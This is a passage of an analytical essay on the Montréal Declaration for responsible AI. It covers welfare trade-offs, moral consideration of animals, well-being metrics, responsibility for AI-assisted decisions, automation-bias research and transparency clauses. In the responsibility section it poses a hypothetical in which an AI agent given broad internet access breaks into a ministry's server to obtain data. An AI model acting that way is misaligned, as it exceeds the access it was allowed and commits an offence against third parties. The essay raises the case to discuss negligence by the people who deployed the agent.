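- **How to add gains and losses.** The clause requires "superior" well-being without explaining whether a large gain for some people can make up for a loss to others.

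### An example with 900 gainers and 100 losers

Suppose a relief agency supports 1,000 people and an AI system recommends a new way to divide its budget. Under the new plan, 900 people gain one unit of well-being each and 100 people lose four units each. The gains total 900 units and the losses 400, so the net gain is 500. Assume for now that the only alternative is to keep the old plan.

On a total-welfare reading, the new plan passes because its net gain of 500 units is more than zero. It would still pass if each of the 100 lost eight units, since the net gain would be 100.

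A reading that protects the worst off requires more information, because those who lose most may not be those who have least. The table shows two possible starting points.

| | Everyone starts at 10 | The 900 start at 5, the 100 at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels afterwards | 11 for the 900, 6 for the 100 | 6 for the 900, 16 for the 100 |
| Net change | +500 | +500 |
| Lowest level | Falls from 10 to 6 | Rises from 5 to 6 |
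| Total-welfare reading | Accept | Accept |
| Worst-off reading | Reject | Accept |
| Rights-based reading | Depends on what the 100 lose | Depends on what the 100 lose |

A milder version gives extra weight to the people who lose, but not a veto. Under this version, the plan fails if a unit lost by the 100 counts more than 2.25 times as much as a unit gained by the 900, because 400 × 2.25 = 900.

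On a rights-based reading, the verdict depends on whether the 100 had a claim to what the agency took away. If the plan cuts their food below what they need to survive, it violates a human right, even if nine million people gain. If they lose a bonus that the agency never promised, they may have no right to it, in which case the plan can go ahead. The preamble gives this reading some support, since it says the principles promote "internationally recognized human rights".

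The result also changes if there is a third option. If the agency could give the 900 people 0.6 units each and take nothing from the other 100, the total gain would be 540, and the AI system's plan would now fail on the total-welfare reading as well. Any harmless option worth more than about 0.56 units to each of the 900 would have this effect. But where the 900 start at 5, the AI system's plan would still be better on the worst-off reading, since it raises the lowest level to 6 and the harmless option raises it only to 5.6. The agency would miss these differences if it examined only the AI system's first recommendation.

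Other principles narrow the choice. Clause 6.1 counts against the plan if the 100 lose because of their ethnicity or religion, regardless of the total. Clause 4.6 favours a more equitable distribution of risks. Under clause 5.2, decisions should be justifiable to the people who bear the consequences, and it would be hard to justify the plan to the 100 by telling them only that the total was positive.

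Clause 6.3 is the most relevant but is awkward to apply. It requires "social and economic benefits for all by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities". If everyone starts at 10, the plan meets neither condition, because it harms 100 people and creates a gap of five units. If the 100 start at 20, the plan narrows the gap from 15 units to 10 but still does not benefit everyone.

The reading rules give no principle priority, so a favourable total under clause 1.4 cannot override the equity principle. The total-welfare reading therefore fits the Declaration as a whole poorly, and it is hard to reconcile with the preamble's warning that numbers cannot determine what has moral value. The text does not clearly support one of the other two readings over the other. Both count against the plan if the losers are poor or have been denied something they were owed, but a reasonable person could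 accept it if the losers are well off and had no special claim.

### Who counts as a sentient being

Philosophers usually call a being sentient if it can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain. People are sentient, and the prevailing scientific view is that other vertebrates are too. An AI system would also be sentient if it could feel anything.

Scholars disagree about whether to extend moral consideration to machines. According to *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, some supporters appeal to the machines' own interests and others to the effects on human character. Opponents fear that extending it would damage human society. Clause 4.5 of the Declaration says AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that resemble people or animals. This fits the argument about character best, because the clause applies whether or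 not the robot feels anything.

The Declaration is unusual in mentioning sentient beings. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, the environmental ethicist Owe (2021) summarised a study she wrote with Seth Baum, which found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI principles. Owe cites the Declaration's wording as a good example but suggests something stronger. The Declaration requires AI to permit the well-being of sentient beings to grow, whereas Owe's wording would make it AI's main purpose to help sentient beings and nature, including rivers and forests, to flourish. A tool that translates diplomatic cables could fairly easily meet the Declaration's standard but could hardly meet Owe's.

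*Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Singer and Tse, 2023) reports that only one of 72 statements of AI ethics, from the government of Serbia, discussed animals, as did none of 77 courses and only seven of more than 200 papers and books. Peter Singer is a philosopher known for arguing that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, and Tse Yip Fai is his colleague. They found far more discussion of the welfare of conscious machines, which they called hypothetical. If the Montreal Declaration was among the 72 statements, they did not count "all sentient beings" as a discussion of animals, which would be fair, since the only clause that names animals is the one about robots.

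None of this settles how much an animal's suffering should count against a human benefit. Owe and Baum deliberately left that question aside, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. But whether a system meets clause 1.4 can depend on the answer. For example, an AI system might advise several neighbouring states to kill two million healthy chickens to stop an outbreak of bird flu, when vaccination would cost more and leave people at slightly higher risk. The cull may be the best option if only people count, but if the birds count as well, vaccination may be better, and the cull would then fail the clause.

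A human-centred reading has reasonable support. Clauses 1.1 and 1.3 refer to "individuals" and "people", who have working conditions and mental capacities to exercise. The preamble bases the principles on a belief about what human beings seek, and asks policymakers to protect "fundamental human capacities and goals". The Declaration also describes its principles as promoting the interests of "people and groups".

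*Avoiding Anthropomoralism* offers a philosophical argument for a similar conclusion. It criticises the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation, a different text that calls for an end to unnecessary animal suffering. It argues that giving equal consideration to the comparable interests of humans and animals overlooks morally relevant capacities, such as self-consciousness and will. Someone who accepts this could still count a chicken's pain, but would give it less weight than a person's.

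The human-centred reading goes too far if it excludes animals entirely. The Montreal Declaration uses "human beings" in several other clauses, so "sentient beings" presumably has a wider meaning. Clause 1.2 also forbids harming "other sentient beings" in pursuit of one's preferences. The most coherent interpretation is probably that AI systems should actively benefit people and should not harm animals without a good reason. This interpretation doesn't settle how to weigh people's interests against those of animals, but an international body would still have to consider the chickens.

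### How Obvia's guide applies the principle

The most detailed attempt to put the principle into practice, Obvia's reflection guide, covers much less than this. Allison Marchildon, Steve Jacob and Aude Marie Marcoux wrote it in October 2021 in response to an organisation's request for a tool based on the Declaration. The English translation followed in October 2025.

On well-being, the guide has five questions. Four ask whether the AI system can help improve these aspects of the lives of "your clients or users":

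- their socio-economic conditions
- their physical health
- their psychological health
- their working conditions

The fifth asks whether the system can affect their stress or anxiety. The team answers each question on a scale from "a lot" to "no", or says that it does not know or the question does not apply. It then suggests improvements.

These are sensible questions for a clinic or a school, where the people who use a system are often the people it affects. They closely follow clauses 1.1 and 1.5, but none covers harm to others (1.2), the exercise of people's capacities (1.3) or the comparison with alternatives (1.4). Four of the five are about whether a system "can help", so a team could truthfully answer "a lot" before anyone had used it, even if a cheaper tool would help more.

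The guide's questions on this principle also leave out animals. The principle is printed above them, including the phrase "all sentient beings", but the questions cover only clients and users. Later questions on sustainable development mention biodiversity, which concerns species and ecosystems more than the suffering of individual animals.

The narrow focus matters most in international decisions, because the people affected are often neither clients nor users. For VIEWS, the clients are foreign ministries and aid agencies, and the users are their analysts. A team could report that the forecasts improve the analysts' working conditions and never consider anyone in Sudan. In the Nigerian flood plan, one might stretch "clients" to include the people who received cash, but it would be much harder to include those who received nothing because they were missing from the social registers.

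Two questions elsewhere in the guide go slightly beyond clients or users. Question 4.2 is about solidarity with the most vulnerable, and question 5.4 is about whether the team has planned to notify affected individuals of errors and data leaks. Neither covers whether the system leaves those people better or worse off. An international agency could fix much of this by replacing "clients or users" with "affected people". It would also need to ask who might end up worse off, and what the best alternative would do for them.

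### Measuring well-being across countries

To answer such questions, an agency needs to decide what a unit of well-being is. Governments and international organisations have designed several measures, but for comparing countries rather than judging a single decision.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the most familiar measure. Countries publish it every quarter as a single figure, which makes comparison easy. But it measures economic output, which can grow while people's lives get worse. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by an independent expert group, notes that healthy life expectancy in North America stagnated in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, despite strong economic growth. GDP can be especially misleading about disasters, because rebuilding a bridge after a flood adds to it but a warning that saves lives may not.

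The Human Development Index (HDI) combines health, education and income, with equal weights. The United Nations report calls this approach transparent but "essentially arbitrary", because nobody has shown that one unit of health is worth one unit of education. The index also moves too slowly to show the effect of a single decision, such as a relief plan for 83,500 people. According to the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

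Another method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. This relies on their own judgement, so no expert has to decide how much health or income matters to them. But many countries do not run such surveys regularly, and they are particularly hard to run during a war. People who have lived with hardship for years may also report being fairly satisfied because they have learned to expect little.

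The UN group instead proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, building on earlier work such as the OECD's Better Life Initiative. The indicators include life satisfaction, loneliness, household income, healthy life expectancy and deaths in conflict. Almost half come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already collect the data. National dashboards can differ considerably, though. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026), in *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, uses 59 measures and publishes seven headline ones every quarter.

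A dashboard avoids hiding a loss in one area behind a gain in another. For the same reason, it cannot say whether people are better off overall when health improves and income falls, which is what clause 1.4 requires someone to decide. A composite index can, but only after its designers have chosen how to weight the parts. The United Nations group describes several ways to do this:

- Statistical methods find weights in the data, but they conceal the value judgements involved.
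- Experts or public consultations can set the weights, but the result depends on whose voices the organisers hear.
- Researchers can derive weights from people's own preferences, but these are difficult to measure.

The group could not agree on a headline index. One option it considered starts with household income and adjusts it up or down according to how equal a society is. A broader version also lowers the score for poor health or a poor environment. The plan for 1,000 people would score higher on such an index if the 100 people who lose were rich than if everyone had started out equal. Choosing an index would therefore settle part of the moral argument before anyone collected data.

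International decisions add two practical problems. Several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late, while CERF initially endorses an anticipatory plan for only two years, so an agency might have to renew a plan before it had the figures to judge it. The experts also found no comprehensive measure of how one country's actions affect people in others. If a German decision harmed people in Sudan, Germany's own indicators would barely change. The Commitment to Development Index, from the Center for Global Development, attempts to measure such effects but mainly covers high-income countries.

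The dashboard has no measure of animal suffering either. It tracks greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity, neither of which would show how two million chickens died.

National measures can help an agency decide which aspects of life to examine, but the agency would learn more about a particular system by surveying the people it affects. In Adamawa, researchers could ask households that received cash before the flood about their meals, debts, health and satisfaction with life, and ask similar households that received help later the same questions. That would show whether early cash was better than late cash. To test the AI forecast under clause 1.4, they would also need to compare it with the best alternative way of deciding when to pay.

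## The responsibility principle and the human final decision

Even the most beneficial AI system will sometimes be wrong, and someone then has to answer for the result. The ninth principle of the Montréal Declaration states that AI systems "must not contribute to lessening the responsibility of human beings" when people have decisions to make. Clauses 9.1 to 9.4 keep responsibility with people, but clause 9.5 is hard to reconcile with the rest because it frees them from blame in certain cases.

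### The five clauses

Under clause 9.1, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, so an official cannot answer a complaint by blaming the model. The wording is oddly narrow, because "human beings" excludes companies, agencies and states as well as machines. The drafters probably meant to exclude only machines, since law and everyday morality routinely hold organisations responsible. The difference matters when a body decides by vote. If 15 ambassadors approve a mission because of a bad forecast, the clause does not settle whether responsibility falls on each of them, on their governments or on the organisation, whose legal responsibility and immunity are a separate matter.

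Clause 9.2 covers decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. A human being must take the final decision "where time and circumstance permit", and that decision "should be free and informed". Because the second requirement uses "should" rather than "must", a person who hastily approves a machine's recommendation breaches only the weaker requirement.

The exception for lack of time is sensible when the urgency comes from events, such as an imminent flood, and a fair reading would limit it to those cases. Organisations can also create urgency themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps the United States military to identify targets. Using it, 20 people in one army corps matched the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior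 commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. A commander who receives more targets per hour has less time to consider each one. If the exception covered this kind of urgency, any organisation could avoid the clause by buying a faster system.

Relief plans with automatic triggers raise a different problem, because no official weighs the decision when the money is released. The UN's emergency fund released money to the Philippines within two minutes of a storm warning, under a plan the Emergency Relief Coordinator had endorsed in advance, with time to think about it. This arguably satisfies clause 9.2, because a person chose the rule and the machine only carried it out. But the Coordinator decided without knowing anything about that particular storm. For cash payments this is a small risk, since money sent to the wrong coast does limited harm. A trigger that imposed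 sanctions or launched a strike would be much harder to defend.

Under clause 9.3, human beings must always make the decision to kill, even when time is short, and they must not transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. States disagree about binding rules of this kind for autonomous and nuclear weapons. The clause rules out fully autonomous weapons, but it is less clear about an officer who spends a few seconds approving each name on a machine's list, since a human being formally decides. Clause 9.2 helps here, because a decision to kill affects a person's life and so should also be free and informed.

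Under clause 9.4, people are responsible for a crime or an offence committed by an AI system if they authorised it or negligently allowed it. Suppose an agency gives an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, unrestricted internet access and asks it to find figures on displaced people. The agent breaks into a ministry's server to get them. Nobody authorised the break-in, but whoever gave the agent such broad access without monitoring it may well have been negligent. The clause depends on national law to define the offence, and the agency's host country may define it differently from the country that owns the server.

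Under clause 9.5, if an AI system causes harm but "is proven to be reliable" and was used as intended, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used it. How much this protects them depends mostly on what "reliable" means.

### What counts as reliable

The glossary of the Montréal Declaration calls an AI system reliable when it performs the task it was designed for in the expected way. It defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "meaning strictly superior to chance".

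Chance is 50% only when there are two equally likely outcomes. If a model has to name which of four regions will need the most aid, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that is right 45% of the time would be useful but fall short of the 51% threshold. With rare events, the threshold is far too easy to pass.

Suppose a relief agency monitors 200 districts, ten of which will have a food crisis in the next three months. One system always predicts "no crisis". Another predicts a crisis in 30 districts and is right about eight of them.

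| | Always predicts "no crisis" | Predicts 30 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Crises it catches | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 22 |
| Districts it gets right | 190 of 200 (95%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |

Both systems are reliable by the glossary's number, and the useless one is the more reliable of the two. If the agency trusted the useless system and sent no food, that system's developer could cite the 95% and invoke clause 9.5. The example is plausible because most of the monthly death counts that VIEWS tries to forecast are zero.

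Counting each kind of error separately solves the problem. The first system misses ten crises and raises no false alarms, while the second misses two crises and raises 22 false alarms. The second is better if a missed crisis does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a false alarm (22 ÷ 8 = 2.75). For hunger, the ratio is surely much higher. The glossary's reference to the task supports this approach, because a system bought to warn of crises has not performed its task if it warns of none.

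Clause 8.3 sets a stricter standard. Before anyone places an AI system on the market, even for free, it must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" and undergo tests that are open to public authorities. A system that predicts only slightly better than chance would be unlikely to pass. Because the Declaration calls for a coherent interpretation, "proven to be reliable" in clause 9.5 should mean at least that the system has passed such tests. However, clause 8.3 sets no numerical threshold, and a foreign ministry that builds a forecasting model for its own use never places it on the market.

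Whether people used the system "as intended" also depends on the wording of the statement of intended use, which the supplier normally writes. If the statement covers only background research, a ministry that acts on a forecast has gone beyond it and loses the protection of clause 9.5. If it covers "humanitarian decisions", almost any use by an aid agency qualifies. An agency should therefore agree on the intended use with its supplier before anything goes wrong.

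### Whether clauses 9.1 and 9.5 leave nobody responsible

Under clause 9.1, the machine cannot be held responsible, and under clause 9.5, the people who built and used it cannot be blamed. The clauses are consistent, because clause 9.1 does not require that someone always be responsible. But together they seem to allow what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is responsible.

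In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn make responsibility gaps unavoidable. On his account, we can fairly hold a person responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternative actions. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, which gives her control and therefore responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that changes its own rules during use may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted, so neither has enough control to be held responsible.

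One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who is diagnosed with cancer suffers real harm, but the programmers still made the right choice. Matthias adds that having a human check the results is no solution, because the system is meant for places where no expert is available. WFP's older hunger models were similarly used in places without a recent survey.

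The obvious reply is that someone still chose to use the machine. A hospital director who installs a learning system knows that it will make mistakes, even if she cannot predict which ones, and she accepts that risk for her patients. Matthias partly concedes this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, but he treats responsibility for what the machine later does as a separate question. The disagreement is about how far responsibility for a choice extends to its results. It seems wrong to blame the director for one false diagnosis if she tested the system carefully and had no better option. But if she skipped the tests, there is no responsibility gap, because she was careless.

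For decision support, the gap may also be smaller than it seems. Clause 9.5 applies to harm "inflicted by an AIS", whereas clause 9.1 applies to decisions that follow from its recommendations. On a strict reading, a forecast that an official can reject does not inflict harm. If a minister withdraws aid workers because of a conflict forecast and local people lose their clinic, the minister's decision did the harm, and clause 9.5 gives the minister no protection. This reading fits the principle well but is not certain, because clause 9.5 also mentions people involved in a system's "use", which could include ministers. It also does not narrow the gap for an automatic payment, where the output leads directly to the result.

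The best defence of clause 9.5 is that blame is only one part of responsibility. Suppose a nurse correctly gives a patient a well-tested vaccine, and the patient has a rare reaction. Blaming the nurse would be unfair and would not prevent the next reaction. But the patient should still receive an explanation and compensation, and the manufacturer should investigate. Clause 9.5 rules out only the blame, while clause 5.4 requires people to report errors and undesirable effects and clause 8.5 calls for sharing them publicly.

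There is also a practical argument against blaming officials for every failure of a system that saves lives on balance. They might return to a worse method for which nobody would criticise them, and more people would then die.

This defence works only if someone pays for the harm. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, so he says society shares the loss, through taxes or insurance for example. Such arrangements are common within countries but much rarer between them, and a family in Sudan that loses its clinic because of a reasonable German decision has no claim on a German insurance fund. The Declaration contains no duty to compensate anyone. An agency that wants to rely on clause 9.5 should therefore set money aside for the people its system harms, which would deal with the most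 serious part of the gap.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) feared that people would blame the wrong person, whereas Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and those behind it.

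Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because a misleading reading made them think there was too much water. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

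An official who gives final approval to an AI system's recommendations could easily be blamed for a failure that others helped cause. An analyst might have to approve or reject forecasts for 200 districts in an eight-hour day, which allows 2.4 minutes for each. If she approves one that misses a famine, the records will show that a human being made the final decision, as clause 9.2 requires, but they may not show that her manager set the quota or that the supplier never tested the model in that region. Clause 9.1 does not make her the only person responsible, since it does not limit responsibility to whoever acted last. In practice, though, requiring a signature also makes the signer an easy person to blame.

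Excusing operators entirely would be a mistake. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Someone who takes a job with the power to stop a machine also takes on some duty to pay attention. A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to how much control each person had. This is difficult when control is shared among a data provider, a modelling team, an analyst and a deciding body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility for a failure becomes harder to attribute as systems become more complex.

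### How signatories and Obvia's guide assign responsibility

Organisations that signed the Declaration do not agree about who is responsible either. The ten or so that Bretel interviewed gave widely different answers:

- One wanted the user and the supplier of an AI system to share responsibility. It thought the supplier should show users how the model reasons so that they can reach their own conclusions.
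- A software company accepted responsibility for its product's results, which could affect self-driving cars or medical robots, but thought its own share was small.
- Another interviewee thought designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms. Within that organisation, however, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who supervised the project from design to launch.
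- An organisation from the social economy relied on collective decisions, with one vote per person and an elected board.

Others spoke about auditing models, obeying privacy law or teaching young people to consider the effects of their actions, without identifying a responsible party.

The view that designers should answer for every consequence contradicts clause 9.5, which that organisation had signed. Delegating responsibility to an ethicist is also doubtful under the Declaration. An ethicist can advise engineers and even stop a launch, but under clause 9.1 the engineers cannot hand over their own share of responsibility. If the ethicist has no power over the budget or the schedule, the arrangement creates another crumple zone.

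These interviews show that such views exist, but not how common they are. Even a random sample of ten from the nearly 150 organisations Bretel contacted would have about a 5% chance of missing a view that a quarter of them held. The real sample was probably less representative, since those who agreed to talk were presumably more interested in ethics than the rest. It included investment funds, start-ups, artists and human rights institutes, but Bretel lists no international organisation or foreign ministry. The interviewees are also anonymous, so nobody can check whether their practice matched their answers.

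Obvia's reflection guide gives project teams three questions on responsibility, which cover part of the five clauses.

| Clause | Closest question in the guide | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 Only humans are responsible | Do you make sure that humans are responsible for the system's decisions and recommendations? | Which humans |
| 9.2 A human takes the final decision | Do you make sure that humans make or validate the decisions it recommends? | Whether the decision is free and informed |
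| 9.3 Humans decide to kill | None | The whole clause |
| 9.4 People answer for offences they authorise or negligently allow | Do you have a procedure for tracking the system's parts, especially in case of legal action? | Who authorised its use, and with what care |
| 9.5 No blame for a reliable system used as intended | None | The standard of reliability and the intended use |

The phrase "make or validate" weakens clause 9.2, because an analyst who clicks "approve" 200 times a day counts as having validated 200 decisions. The answer scale also suits these questions badly, because a team can reply that it "somewhat" makes sure humans are responsible, when a duty of this kind is either met or not.

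But the question about tracking improves on the Declaration, because none of the five clauses requires an organisation to keep records. Without records, nobody can prove negligence under clause 9.4 or reliability under clause 9.5. For an international decision, useful records would include the version of the model, the forecast as the official saw it, any other evidence available at the time and the official's reasons.

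### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Clause 9.2 seems to assume that a human improves the decision, or at least stops the worst errors. Decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, cast doubt on this. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The second error is especially dangerous in crisis forecasting, since an official who receives no warning about a district has no particular reason to look at it.

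Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Clause 9.2 most resembles a Canadian directive he cites, which requires a human to make a federal agency's final decision when the impact is likely to be high.

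Green concluded that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk assessments, but usually to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same score. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

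He also argued that oversight rules protect the people who choose bad systems. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This is another example of Elish's crumple zone, here supported by a written policy.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Green notes that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. They knew the field and could look at other information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that experiments with people recruited online often fail to reflect the knowledge of real decision-makers and the institutions they work in. Such experiments may therefore underestimate experienced officials.

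Studies of professionals provide a better test. In one of the largest, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic system that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In this experiment, using a fairer system therefore reduced bias more than having a person check a discriminatory one.

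The most relevant experiment on security decisions is more encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

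Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in trials where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

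The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading. Only around half of the trials had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count most likely includes participants who had already chosen the right answer and kept it.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but they differed from the public in other ways. They knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, getting 77% correct compared with the public's 52%. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were around 22 years old and had never commanded anyone in war. Someone who can resist bad advice about the shape of a wing may still accept a bad forecast about a rebel group, since no guide exists for such forecasts.

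Rejecting a machine's good advice can be just as deadly as following its bad advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Clause 9.2 would have left the final decision with the crew.

### Advice from language models

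No published experiment seems to have tested whether diplomats or officials of international organisations catch errors in a language model's advice. The evidence comes from other professions and older systems, and there are reasons to think language models make the problem worse.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two ways language models differ from earlier sources of automated advice. They provide fluent explanations, which make their advice seem more credible. They also write about every subject in the same confident voice, so a user without specialist knowledge has few ways to tell a strong answer from a weak one. A trade official will notice a mistake about tariffs but may not notice one about clan politics in Somalia.

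fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* cites a 2024 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams of people and AI did well at creating content and badly at making decisions. This suggests that a diplomat might reasonably use a language model to draft a speech but should be more careful about asking it whether to support a ceasefire. The AI systems in those studies are now old, so the exact results may not hold today.

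Better models do not necessarily make human oversight easier. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 50 good summaries in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to judge the predictions. Now that teams of the best bots match teams of professional forecasters, an ordinary official who overrides a good bot's probability will often make it less accurate.

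This weakens the argument that people should make the final decision because they will correct the machine, but not the argument that they should make it because a decision involves more than a forecast. An AI system may estimate the chance of a war better than any ambassador, but someone still has to decide how many soldiers' lives are worth risking to prevent it. The Declaration's preamble leaves such choices to people. On this view, officials should usually accept a well-tested probability, unless they have information the model lacks, and spend most of their time deciding how to respond.

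In practice the two are hard to separate. Green reviews experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without noticing. A ministry that receives a monthly forecast of deaths may start to care more about deaths than about displacement or torture, simply because it has a number for deaths.

### What makes a decision free and informed

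The Montréal Declaration does not define "free and informed", but the policies Green examined suggest a starting point. They call for a decision-maker who has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green's evidence shows that a person can have the required authority and explanations and still decide badly, so these conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient.

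A decision is free only if the official could realistically have made a different one. Formal authority is not enough if rejecting a recommendation requires a ten-page justification while accepting it requires a click, or if an official who wrongly overrides the system loses her job while one who wrongly follows it keeps hers. In international bodies, officials from a small state that depends on a larger one for aid may also not feel free to question a forecast that the larger state supplied. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how approval of individual decisions turns into rubber-stamping as their number rises, so a limit on cases per day would protect this freedom more than adding to the written policy.

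To make an informed decision, an official mainly needs to know how often the system is wrong and in what way. For the agency with 200 districts, "95% accurate" is misleading, whereas "catches none of ten crises" is enough to reject the system. Few officials could follow the mathematics of a conflict model, and they do not need to. The West Point results suggest that people with suitable training can make good use of simple information about testing. Officials also need some evidence from outside the system, because an ambassador who reads only a model's summary of 40 speeches has no basis for disagreeing with it.

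The order in which people receive information also matters. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can improve their use of it. An aid agency could do this at little expense by having its analysts write down which districts worry them most before they open the forecast, then explain any changes they make. This would also leave a record of what the analysts contributed.

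*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links human control to responsibility through two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The Nigerian flood plan does fairly well on both, because officials chose the thresholds for stated reasons and the Coordinator approved them. A forecast that reaches a minister through three unsigned briefs does badly on tracing, even though a human makes the final decision.

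An agency can test whether its officials provide a useful check by having them review a system's recommendations on past cases whose outcomes it knows. Suppose they review 400 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. If they reject five of the wrong ones and 38 of the 380 correct ones, they prevent five errors but cause 38. The agency would then do better to change the system, the training or the officials' role. Counting the 43 disagreements would not reveal that the officials were usually wrong when they disagreed.

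The Parliament Magazine article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for European law to require tests of this sort. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Green would go further and require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for important decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. This would move the main responsibility from the analyst who signs to the leaders who choose the system, because they have most of the control. A legislature or a public consultation could give that approval for a national agency. An international agency would first have to decide which public to ask, since its forecasts may affect people in dozens of countries.

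## The democratic participation principle: explanation, inspection and disclosure

Democratic participation, the fifth principle of the Montreal Declaration, has ten clauses, more than any other principle. Nine of them help people keep AI systems under control. Public approval is a small part of the principle, since only clause 5.6, on citizens' deliberation, gives the public a say in what a system is for, and no clause mentions voting.

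| Purpose | Clauses | What they require | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5.1, 5.2 | Creators must understand the system, and its decisions should be justifiable. | Creators, users and affected people |
| Inspection and verification | 5.3, 5.5, 5.7 | Outsiders must have access to the code, and it must always be possible to verify what the system does. | Public authorities and stakeholders, or everyone if a public authority uses the algorithm to make decisions |
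| Reporting of faults | 5.4 | Anyone who discovers errors, unexpected effects, security breaches or data leaks must report them. | Public authorities, stakeholders and those affected |
| Disclosure | 5.8, 5.9 | People should know when an AI system has made a decision about them and when they are talking to a chatbot. | People who use a service |
| Open research | 5.10 | AI research should remain open and accessible. | Everyone |

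These clauses belong under democratic participation because people cannot hold an institution to account for a decision they cannot examine. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, note that opacity can be institutional as well as technical. The VIEWS conflict forecasts are an example, since anyone can read the code but foreign ministries rarely reveal what they do with the results.

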